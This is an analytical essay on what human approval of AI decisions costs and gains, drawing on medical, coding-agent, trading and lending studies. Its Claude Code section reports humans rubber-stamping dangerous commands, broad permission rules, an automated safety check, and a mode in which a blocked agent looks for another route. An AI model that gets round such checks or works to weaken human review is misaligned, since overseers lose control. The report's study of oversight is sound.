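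Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested a similar tool on a much larger scale. The tool, AI Consult, reads the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Abaluck and colleagues point out that such comparisons rely on reading records afterwards, so they can't detect what the clinician failed to notice or write down.

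In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o according to Michigan Public (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences in clinics and clinicians between the groups, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

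Treatment failure is rare, so benefits are hard to detect. A simple trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 15. The clinical notes, which are easier to compare, did improve. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI.

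Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's most serious warnings and judged 92% to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28% of cases. This suggests that the clinics were wasting good advice, but the trial had no group in which the AI made the final decision. An expert who reads only the notes also may not know why a clinician ignored a warning.

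The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits. Judges rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67.1%. They preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 11.3%. The AI was better at identifying warning signs and following guidelines, while physicians were better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department.

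Nobody knows whether the physicians read the AI's advice before deciding. If they did, these results would mean that their overrides made decisions worse nearly twice as often as they made them better. Another limitation is that the judges could see which recommendations came from the AI. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the complaints were simple and that the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The study excluded those cases, so its result is better evidence for selective automation than for full delegation.

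### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for letting people keep the final decision comes from a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In standard practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with screening in which AI scored each examination's risk, sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas on the images. The AI was thus given authority over how many radiologists read each examination, but radiologists still read every one and decided whom to call back for further tests.

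| | Two radiologists | AI and radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The figures for cancers found per 1,000 women come from an earlier analysis of the same trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises that analysis and reports a 44.2% fall in the radiologists' reading workload. Under standard practice, 100 examinations require 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves about 112, so roughly 88 of the 100 examinations went to one radiologist and 12 to two, ignoring any extra readings to settle disagreements.

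The trial can't show what share of AI's value this arrangement captured, because no group relied on AI alone. Full delegation would have removed all the reading, whereas this arrangement removed 44% of it, but AI alone might have been more or less accurate. A health service short of radiologists can still gain a great deal from the arrangement, since it can find more cancers with little more than half the reading.

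The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. AI helped to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but cancers that appeared between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could have been chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening round. They might have been found then, later or never. Finding them early may save lives or lead to needless treatment, but the trial did not measure either.

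### Where AI acts

Adjusting insulin is a good candidate for delegation because the dose has to change often and a blood test soon shows the result. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI that adjusted their doses. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted the dose in the usual way.

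The trial compared AI with usual care, not with a physician approving each of the AI's dose changes. How much of the improvement would remain with such approval depends on how quickly the physician replied. Suppose reaching the right dose takes five changes, and usual care takes exactly 56 days. If each approval took a day, patients would need 20 days, and advisory use would capture 88% of the time saved. If each took a week, they would need 50 days, and it would capture 15%. The AI's advantage may have come mainly from being available every day.

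Autonomous eye screening goes further because no specialist reviews the program's negative results. Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening is meant to find the damage before it threatens sight. Sánchez reports a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. Based on these figures, the system would flag about 174 of the 200, along with 74 healthy people, so specialists would see about 250 patients instead of 1,000. If specialists' time had been the main limit on screening, the clinic could screen up to four times as many people with the same staff. It would gain less if patients wait mainly for cameras, technicians or appointments. The system would also send home about 26 patients with the disease. A specialist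 who checked every image might catch some of them, but the clinic would then lose the extra capacity.

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatments or renewing controlled drugs. These limits resemble approval by exception, but in the first of the pilot's three phases a licensed practitioner must authorise every request.

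Doctors were still reviewing every order in the pilot in July 2026, despite its reputation as the start of autonomous prescribing, though the company expected to automate renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be halted, citing side effects and drug interactions.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, the doctors would have objected to about 65 renewals that the AI would have issued on its own. The main open question is whether those objections protected patients or only delayed their medicine. The state office says that Doctronic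 rated its disagreements with supervising clinicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk, and that no one had reported a serious safety incident about three months in. But the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, the sample is small, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits at that stage.

### The dispute over physician oversight

The most direct argument so far against letting physicians keep the final decision appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, including those who use AI, at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect physicians who correct the AI to make its work worse, and predict that AI could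 take over some workflows by 2030.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in that outcome. Medical Economics notes that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. Ezekiel Emanuel, the lead author, is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser.

Much of the essay's evidence compares AI with physicians who had no AI, and some of these comparisons were uneven. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such results are little evidence of how physicians would perform if they could consult the same AI. For that, the essay relies on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians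 with AI did not outperform AI alone. But the essay's policy conclusion depends on the stronger claim that physicians make the AI's results worse.

The essay gives two reasons to expect harm. Experts tend to reject advice from algorithms even when they know it is better than their own judgement, which fits what the Kenyan clinicians did with their warnings. Physicians may also lose skill as they come to depend on AI. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of colonoscopies with a computer aid and 40.4% without it. In a separate study, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. That study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall.

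The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The example is well chosen because a patient with chest pain may need someone to examine them and act within minutes, but it is less relevant to the five tasks in the essay, which acknowledges that AI can't yet take over physical procedures.

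Ranji makes a more damaging objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Doctors have spent decades improving measurable steps in care, such as following a guideline, and have often found that patients were no better off. Most studies of AI measure these kinds of steps, often with simulated patients. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. Because the AI in that trial only advised, the result is hard for either side to use. It could mean that better diagnoses made little difference to these patients, or that clinicians ignored advice that would have helped.

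Prasad, a physician who has written about the angry reaction to the essay, thinks it is entirely possible that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, whether or not those doctors use AI. The trials on written cases support this view, since AI alone scored highest in every one, and they tested only the oldest models. They don't show that AI alone would also do best with patients whose history nobody has yet taken, and the Nigerian study gives a reason to doubt it.

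The trials offer much weaker support for the claim that oversight makes care worse. Physicians in the trials wrote their own answers with AI's help, whereas a supervisor starts from the AI's answer and changes it only when something looks wrong. Supervisors would probably change fewer of the AI's good decisions, so Goh's 11% is a poor guide to what they would do. They might also miss more of its errors, as experiments that plant wrong advice suggest. Testing the claim would require randomly assigning real patients to AI alone or to AI with a supervising physician and following their health, which none of the trials either side cites did.

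The trials also do not show that physicians must remain in the loop, which is the American Medical Association's position. The Swedish trial shows that AI and radiologists together can outperform radiologists alone, which Emanuel and colleagues would not dispute.

Even if AI alone proved better, hospitals that keep the final decision with physicians would not immediately lose to those that don't. The medical reference service epocrates points out that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules are based on human supervision. In the United States, a hospital that let AI decide alone would struggle to get paid. In most states it would also break the law if the AI prescribed drugs, and Utah had to waive rules to let Doctronic try this.

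## What delay and volume cost when a person must approve

In the insulin example, advisory use captured 88% of the time saved if each approval took a day, and 15% if it took a week. Approval time depends on the approver's workload as well as their speed, because a recommendation that needs six minutes of attention may wait for hours behind others.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on the average case and so can clear 10 an hour, while the AI's recommendations arrive at random times. In the standard model of such a queue, the average number of hours from a case's arrival to the decision is

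1 / (cases the reviewer can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour)

When 8 cases arrive each hour, a case takes half an hour on average, including 24 minutes of waiting. When 9.5 arrive, the average is two hours. At 10, the backlog grows without limit, even though the reviewer looks fast enough to keep up, because time spent idle in a quiet spell can't be used when a rush follows.

Now suppose that a decision loses half its value each hour. The average fraction of value that survives is

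S / (S + 0.69)

where S is the reviewer's spare capacity in cases per hour and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 8 arrivals an hour, S is 2 and about 74% of the value survives. With 9.5 arrivals, S is 0.5 and 42% survives. If every case took exactly two hours, only 25% would survive, but many cases get through much faster than the average.

Sending the reviewer more work can therefore reduce the total value of what they approve. Eight cases an hour that keep 74% of their value are worth about as much as 5.9 instant decisions, while 9.5 cases that keep 42% are worth only 4.0. At this rate of decay, 8 an hour is close to the best load, and an organisation whose AI produces more would do better to discard the surplus than to queue it. It could also have the reviewer take the newest cases first, since the older ones have already lost much of their value.

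In the model, cases arrive independently, review times vary widely around the average, and the reviewer takes cases in order without taking breaks or rushing. If every review took exactly six minutes, the two averages would fall to 18 and 63 minutes. If cases came in bursts, the delays would be longer. Real reviewers may speed up when a backlog builds, which shortens the queue but leaves less time for each case.

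How much any of this matters depends on how quickly the decision loses value.

| Time in which a decision loses half its value | Value left at 8 cases an hour | Value left at 9.5 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 1% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 42% |
| 1 day | 99% | 95% |
| 30 days | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Choosing a supplier or a factory site belongs near the bottom of the table, where waiting for approval loses almost none of the decision's value. Some trading and military decisions belong at the top, where even a reviewer with no backlog is too slow. If a decision loses half its value every minute, the reviewer's six minutes per case would leave only 19% of it.

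### Cooling Google's data centres

Google has used AI both to advise its data-centre operators and to control the equipment directly. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other cooling equipment. They tested it at one working data centre by switching the recommendations on and off, and it consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

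Two years later, the AI was setting the controls. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators suggested this after finding that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and picks the actions that should use the least energy. If an operator needed two minutes to check and carry out each round of decisions, a single data centre would take up 9.6 hours of staff time a day.

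Direct control saved about 30% on average. The two published figures measure different things, so dividing the 40% by the 30% to get a captured share of 133% would not show that people improved on the AI by a third. The 40% is a cut in cooling energy at one site, compared with the same site when the recommendations were off. The 30% comes from several data centres, measures energy per unit of cooling, and compares the AI with past performance. The operators had also learned from the recommendation system, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. If the past performance included some of that learning, the 30% understates AI's total contribution.

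Google also limited the autonomous system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later as the system gathered data, and Google planned to widen the range. If people had checked every suggestion, the system might have had more freedom to propose unusual settings. The 2016 test shows what the recommendations could save when people carried them out. The operators' complaint suggests that they would have saved less in ordinary use, when operators had other work to do, but the test didn't measure that.

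### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are routine and should go ahead, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when testers had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check, the basis of what Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

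The testers stopped only 6 of the dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, but would have interrupted the user at every command. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs for longer. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless commands the automated check would block.

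People give larger decisions more attention. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are probably requests for small changes, but they show that the same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny have views about what the agent should do.

Users also approve less by hand as they gain experience. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users automatically approve every Claude Code action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with practice. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which appears in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among the company's own staff. According to the study, some users may just be switching off a default that never suited them.

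By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a program lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking about each action. This is approval by exception, with a program determining the exceptions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

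Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. If an agent that needs approval for every action raised a developer's output by 50%, a further 25% increase would bring the total gain to 87.5%, so approving each action would capture 57% of that gain. But developers chose which mode to use, and the more productive ones may have been more likely to choose auto mode.

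### Whether code review has become the slow step

Developers who stop approving each command still have to review the finished change. At Adobe and Nuro, for instance, agents run in auto mode and hand engineers completed pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report from GitHub, the largest host of shared code, that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells analytics to software teams. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review grew more than fivefold, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. Comparing the two extremes probably overstates the typical change.

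*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company much more closely. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. By April 2026, output per active developer had doubled and the company's total had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold. The number of pull requests per reviewer had therefore roughly doubled.

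| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals (those without comments) roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests without it. A reviewer can read closely and still approve silently, but it's hard to believe that most of the added silent approvals followed a close reading.

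The company got its extra output without obvious signs of trouble. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught much. He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects and don't assess how easy the code will be to maintain. AI-written changes took longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same author.

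*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found similar strain in a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of the respondents, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. About 35% felt that at least half of the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Only 9% of the developers invited took part, so those with complaints may be overrepresented.

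Most respondents thought that AI review tools made their reviews better and faster, but those who used them found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. Reviewers can also no longer save time by looking less closely at work from colleagues with a good record. One interviewee now checks every change as closely as an intern's, because nobody can tell how much of it the author has read.

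Organizations disagree about whether people should review code. StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code, while the Debian project requires human review of every change.

### When the laboratory is the limit

Science has a similar backlog, but much of it would remain if nobody had to approve anything. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the online panels used to recruit the scientists may have attracted frequent users of AI.

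Some of the delay comes from checking. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which uses OpenAI's data on 1,819 academics, also found that scientists asked ChatGPT for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise.

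Fields differ in how AI output can be checked. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make and test a predicted protein to find out whether it works. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that computational fields can complete the whole cycle of hypothesis and test on a computer. In physical fields, checking the AI's output means running the experiment. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, says that robots can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

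Suppose a biology laboratory takes three weeks to run each experiment and its director takes an hour to approve it. Dropping the approval would shorten the cycle from 505 hours to 504. If the laboratory can run 20 experiments a month and AI proposes 200, faster approval would only mean that proposals wait for laboratory capacity instead of for the director.

The director's choice of which 20 to run matters a great deal, though. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice should reflect how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Delay barely reduces the value of advisory use here. As with the board that makes twelve decisions a year, the question is whether the director or the AI chooses better. The survey doesn't help answer that, because Codreanu and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the untested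 hypotheses.

If robots can eventually run more kinds of experiments, or simulations become good enough to replace some experiments, human approval could become the slow step here too.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The reviewer in the earlier example clears 10 cases an hour. The table compares five responses if a better AI raises the number arriving each hour from 9.5 to 95 and decisions lose half their value every hour. It counts only losses from delay, not from mistakes.

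| Response | Cases a person examines carefully per hour | Value left after delay | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers with a shared queue | 95 | 84% | None |
| One person approves each hour's cases as a batch | Few | 72% at most | None formally, most in practice |
| Approval by exception, with 8 cases sent to one reviewer | 8 | 98% | 87 of 95 |
| Preset limits, with anything outside them blocked | None | 100% | All those within the limits |
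| One reviewer samples 8 cases afterwards | 8 | 100% | All 95 |

Adding reviewers can reduce delays disproportionately. When 9.5 cases arrive each hour, a second reviewer cuts the average time per case from two hours to under eight minutes. If ten people shared a queue receiving 95 cases an hour, each case would take about 16 minutes on average, because nobody would sit idle while cases waited. Adding reviewers is the only response that delegates nothing, as long as they all keep reading. But the staff has to grow as fast as the AI's output, and it did not at the company that He and colleagues studied.

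Batch approval saves effort only if one judgement can cover many cases. A person who gives an hour to 95 unrelated cases has 38 seconds for each, and the AI will in effect decide most of them. A coding plan is a better kind of batch, in which the user decides what the agent should do and the agent decides how to do it. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users keep a good deal of real authority over what the agent does, but they give up nearly all authority over how.

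When people review only the exceptions, they delegate the sorting as well as the ordinary cases, because whatever separates the 8 from the 87 determines what the reviewer never sees. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tested this kind of sorting on 33,707 pull requests by agents. Developers had accepted 28.3% of them almost at once. Using simple features such as the size of a change and the types of file it touched, a model could flag 20% of the pull requests and catch 69% of those needing the most effort. But the model predicted effort, which is different from danger. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the problem it was written for but would have spoiled how nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after accepting it.

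Cost is another reason to keep people for the difficult part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that raising an AI system from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as making it good. In their model of image-recognition work, a firm often does best to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. Automating more of the task becomes worthwhile when many firms share one system and its development cost.

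People can set limits in advance and let the AI make every individual decision within them, as Google's operators did with cooling. The organisation's control is then only as good as the limits. Limits can also loosen gradually, as when Claude Code users keep adding standing rules to avoid being interrupted.

With sampling afterwards, the AI makes every decision and a person checks some of them later, which suits decisions that people can reverse. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer would check 320 of 3,800 decisions. If 1% were faulty and the reviewer recognised every fault they saw, they would find about 3 of the 38. That is too few to protect the affected customers, but a month or two of samples would be enough to reveal that the error rate had doubled. An organisation that approves by exception can also sample the cases its reviewer would not otherwise see, to check whether the sorting still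 works.

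## Evidence from lending, investing and trading

A loan officer can usually talk to a borrower for half an hour without losing the loan, but an order on a stock exchange can arrive a hundred-thousandth of a second too late. Requiring a person to approve each decision therefore eliminates AI's advantage in some financial work, while in other work that person may add to it.

### Races between trading programs

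High-frequency trading firms use programs that trade within tiny fractions of a second, and they compete partly over out-of-date prices. When American share prices jump on a Chicago exchange, offers to trade related assets elsewhere are briefly mispriced. The traders who posted those offers race to cancel them, while other firms race to accept them first and profit at the posters' expense.

Ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost these races. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies in autumn 2015, including messages about failed orders. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, this came to 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

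Firms raced to trade shares in each of the 100 largest companies an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is at least 20,000 times as long. A late order in a race is worth nothing, unlike a late decision in the decay calculation for the queue of cases, which kept some of its value. A firm that required a person to approve each order would therefore capture nothing from these races.

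It would also lose money on the approvals. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had a loss one second later. If approval took a minute and the approver cost £60 an hour, each approval would use up half the average prize even if the price didn't move. A firm that entered every race in the shares of the 100 largest companies would need more than 100 approvers working at once.

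These small prizes add up because races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in those companies. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. The six most active firms won 82% of the races.

### Strategies and orders

People at these firms make their decisions before a race starts. They choose which price movements the program responds to, how much money it can risk and when it must stop. They also decide whether to pay for faster equipment, such as microwave links between markets. The program then places orders within those limits without a person approving each one, much as Google's cooling system adjusts pumps.

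A person would find it hard to judge a single order even with plenty of time. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If all trades were the same size, it would take about 35,000 of them to have an 80% chance of telling that record from coin-tossing. A program that makes 5,000 trades a day makes that many in seven days, while someone who makes 50 investments a year would need 700 years. People can therefore supervise a fast strategy by its results, even though they can't approve its orders.

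Most investors do not need to win races. By the London estimates, races cost other traders about £53 on every £1 million they trade. A pension fund bears this cost whether its investment committee decides in a minute or a month. The fund may lose far more if the price moves while the committee deliberates, but that depends on whether other investors have found the same reason to buy. The committee can also choose the shares and have a program place the orders, the step where speed matters most.

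The value of speed depends partly on the exchange's rules. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so one firm wins the race to trade even when every firm has the same information and equipment. Under frequent batch auctions, a proposed alternative, an exchange would collect orders over a short interval and process them together. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would cut the market's trading costs by 17%. Other investors therefore lose much of what the winners gain, and a rule that applied to every firm could remove that gain without putting any one firm at a disadvantage.

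### Two experiments in lending

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large American car-loan company that introduced an automated system in 2013 for underwriting, which means deciding whether to make a loan and on what terms. The company randomly assigned each application to the system or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

| | Human underwriters | Automated system |
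|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Same, for loans just below a risk limit | 26.9% | 34.4% |
| Loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |

Many of the loans were still running, so the profits include projected payments, but the difference was almost the same for completed loans. The system also charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

The second row suggests that part of the difference came from incentives. The company competes with other lenders for each loan, and it restricts loans above 125% of the car's value when the borrower is high-risk. Human underwriters approved many risky borrowers for loans just below that limit, at lower interest rates than the system charged, as one would expect from people trying to win business within the rules. The company might have recovered some of the lost profit by changing what it rewarded, without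 automating anything.

The other part of the difference came from complexity. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. Jansen and colleagues define a complex loan as one whose chance of default is hard to predict, and automation helped most on these loans. Selective automation usually gives people the hard cases. If the company had sent its complex loans to its underwriters, it would have given up much of the benefit.

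A second experiment reflects better on human judgement. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. All subscribed to a service that uses a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. In November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received a slider for adjusting the recommended limit and were told to use it when they had information the model lacked.

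Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest. Those with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media.

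Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello sits on the scoring service's advisory board. The suppliers without a slider could also still make the final decision. Before the experiment, the average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62%. The experiment therefore compares less discretion with more, and does not show what the model would have achieved alone.

### Why the results differ

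The car-loan experiment compared full automation with underwriters who had no AI recommendation. Automation's gain was 2.7 percentage points of profit, but because the experiment didn't test AI advice, it can't show how much of that gain is captured when people keep the final decision. Underwriters who saw the system's assessment might have achieved most of the gain, or they might have kept cutting rates to win loans.

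The two groups of lenders also had different information. Car-loan underwriters work mainly from an application sent by a dealer, which the system can read too. A supplier may visit its customer's premises, hear about a delayed contract or notice that orders have fallen. A computer has the advantage on a complex car loan, where there is plenty of data but it is hard to combine, while someone who knows the owner has the advantage on a private company with no public accounts or social media. Both can be called "hard cases", so a lender that sends all its hard cases to people will do better on the private companies and worse on the complex car loans.

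Incentives may have differed too. A supplier that gives too much credit to a bad customer risks not being paid for its own goods, but Costello and colleagues could not observe how the suppliers rewarded the staff who set the limits.

### Loan officers with the final say

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has used AI both to make lending decisions and to advise the people who make them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lender's AI decided every application alone from 2021 to mid-2023. A regulatory cap on interest rates then limited how much the AI could charge risky borrowers, and it rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. The company hired loan officers to take over the final decision. They read the AI's report, meet the borrower online for about half an hour, and set the terms.

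On about 18,500 loans from 2024, the officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan (about $1,800) per loan. The AI's recommended terms would have earned 13,377 yuan, or 1.7% more. The officers improved on the AI's terms in 52% of cases, but some large losses lowered their average. The half-hour meeting costs little compared with the profit on a loan, so the result depends mainly on how good the officers' changes are.

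The AI's figure, though, assumes that borrowers would have accepted an average interest rate of 18.2% instead of the officers' 14.5%, and repaid just as reliably. It also counts profits on loans that the AI wanted to refuse, which made up 61% of the sample. With the AI in charge, the company would have had to lend that money elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have earned the average rate on other loans, they reached the same conclusions about when officers help. But a company that was already turning away too many applicants may not have had enough other loans to make. The sample also excludes applicants whom the officers rejected, so it can't show whether those refusals were wise.

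The study is more informative about when the officers helped. They did better when their notes recorded facts such as a son's willingness to help repay or a firm's standing with its suppliers. Each of these signs of extra information was associated with an improvement of 0.2% to 0.9% of the amount lent. Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or lagged behind colleagues in approvals. They also did worse at the end of the day on Fridays and in the half-hour before dinner. Complexity and fatigue together explained nearly four times as much of the variation in their results as the extra information did.

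Some of these problems are easier to fix than the AI. After the company began explicitly counting defaults in its officers' evaluations in July 2024, the officers' extra information added more to profits and most of the incentive problems did less harm, although complexity and fatigue did more. Encouraging officers to question the AI's recommendations may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do so.

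### When conditions change

Comparisons from ordinary years may miss part of what human underwriters contribute. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automate many more loans above certain credit scores, so borrowers just above and just below such a score are similar but tend to get different kinds of underwriting. Automated and human-approved loans performed about equally well before the pandemic, but automated loans defaulted more often after it began.

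Human underwriters had responded by lending less and for shorter periods. The systems' models were built on earlier data and didn't adjust in time. Lenders that had kept some human underwriters moved only modestly more applications to them, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring took time. A lender that expects people to step in during a crisis therefore has to pay for spare staff in normal years.

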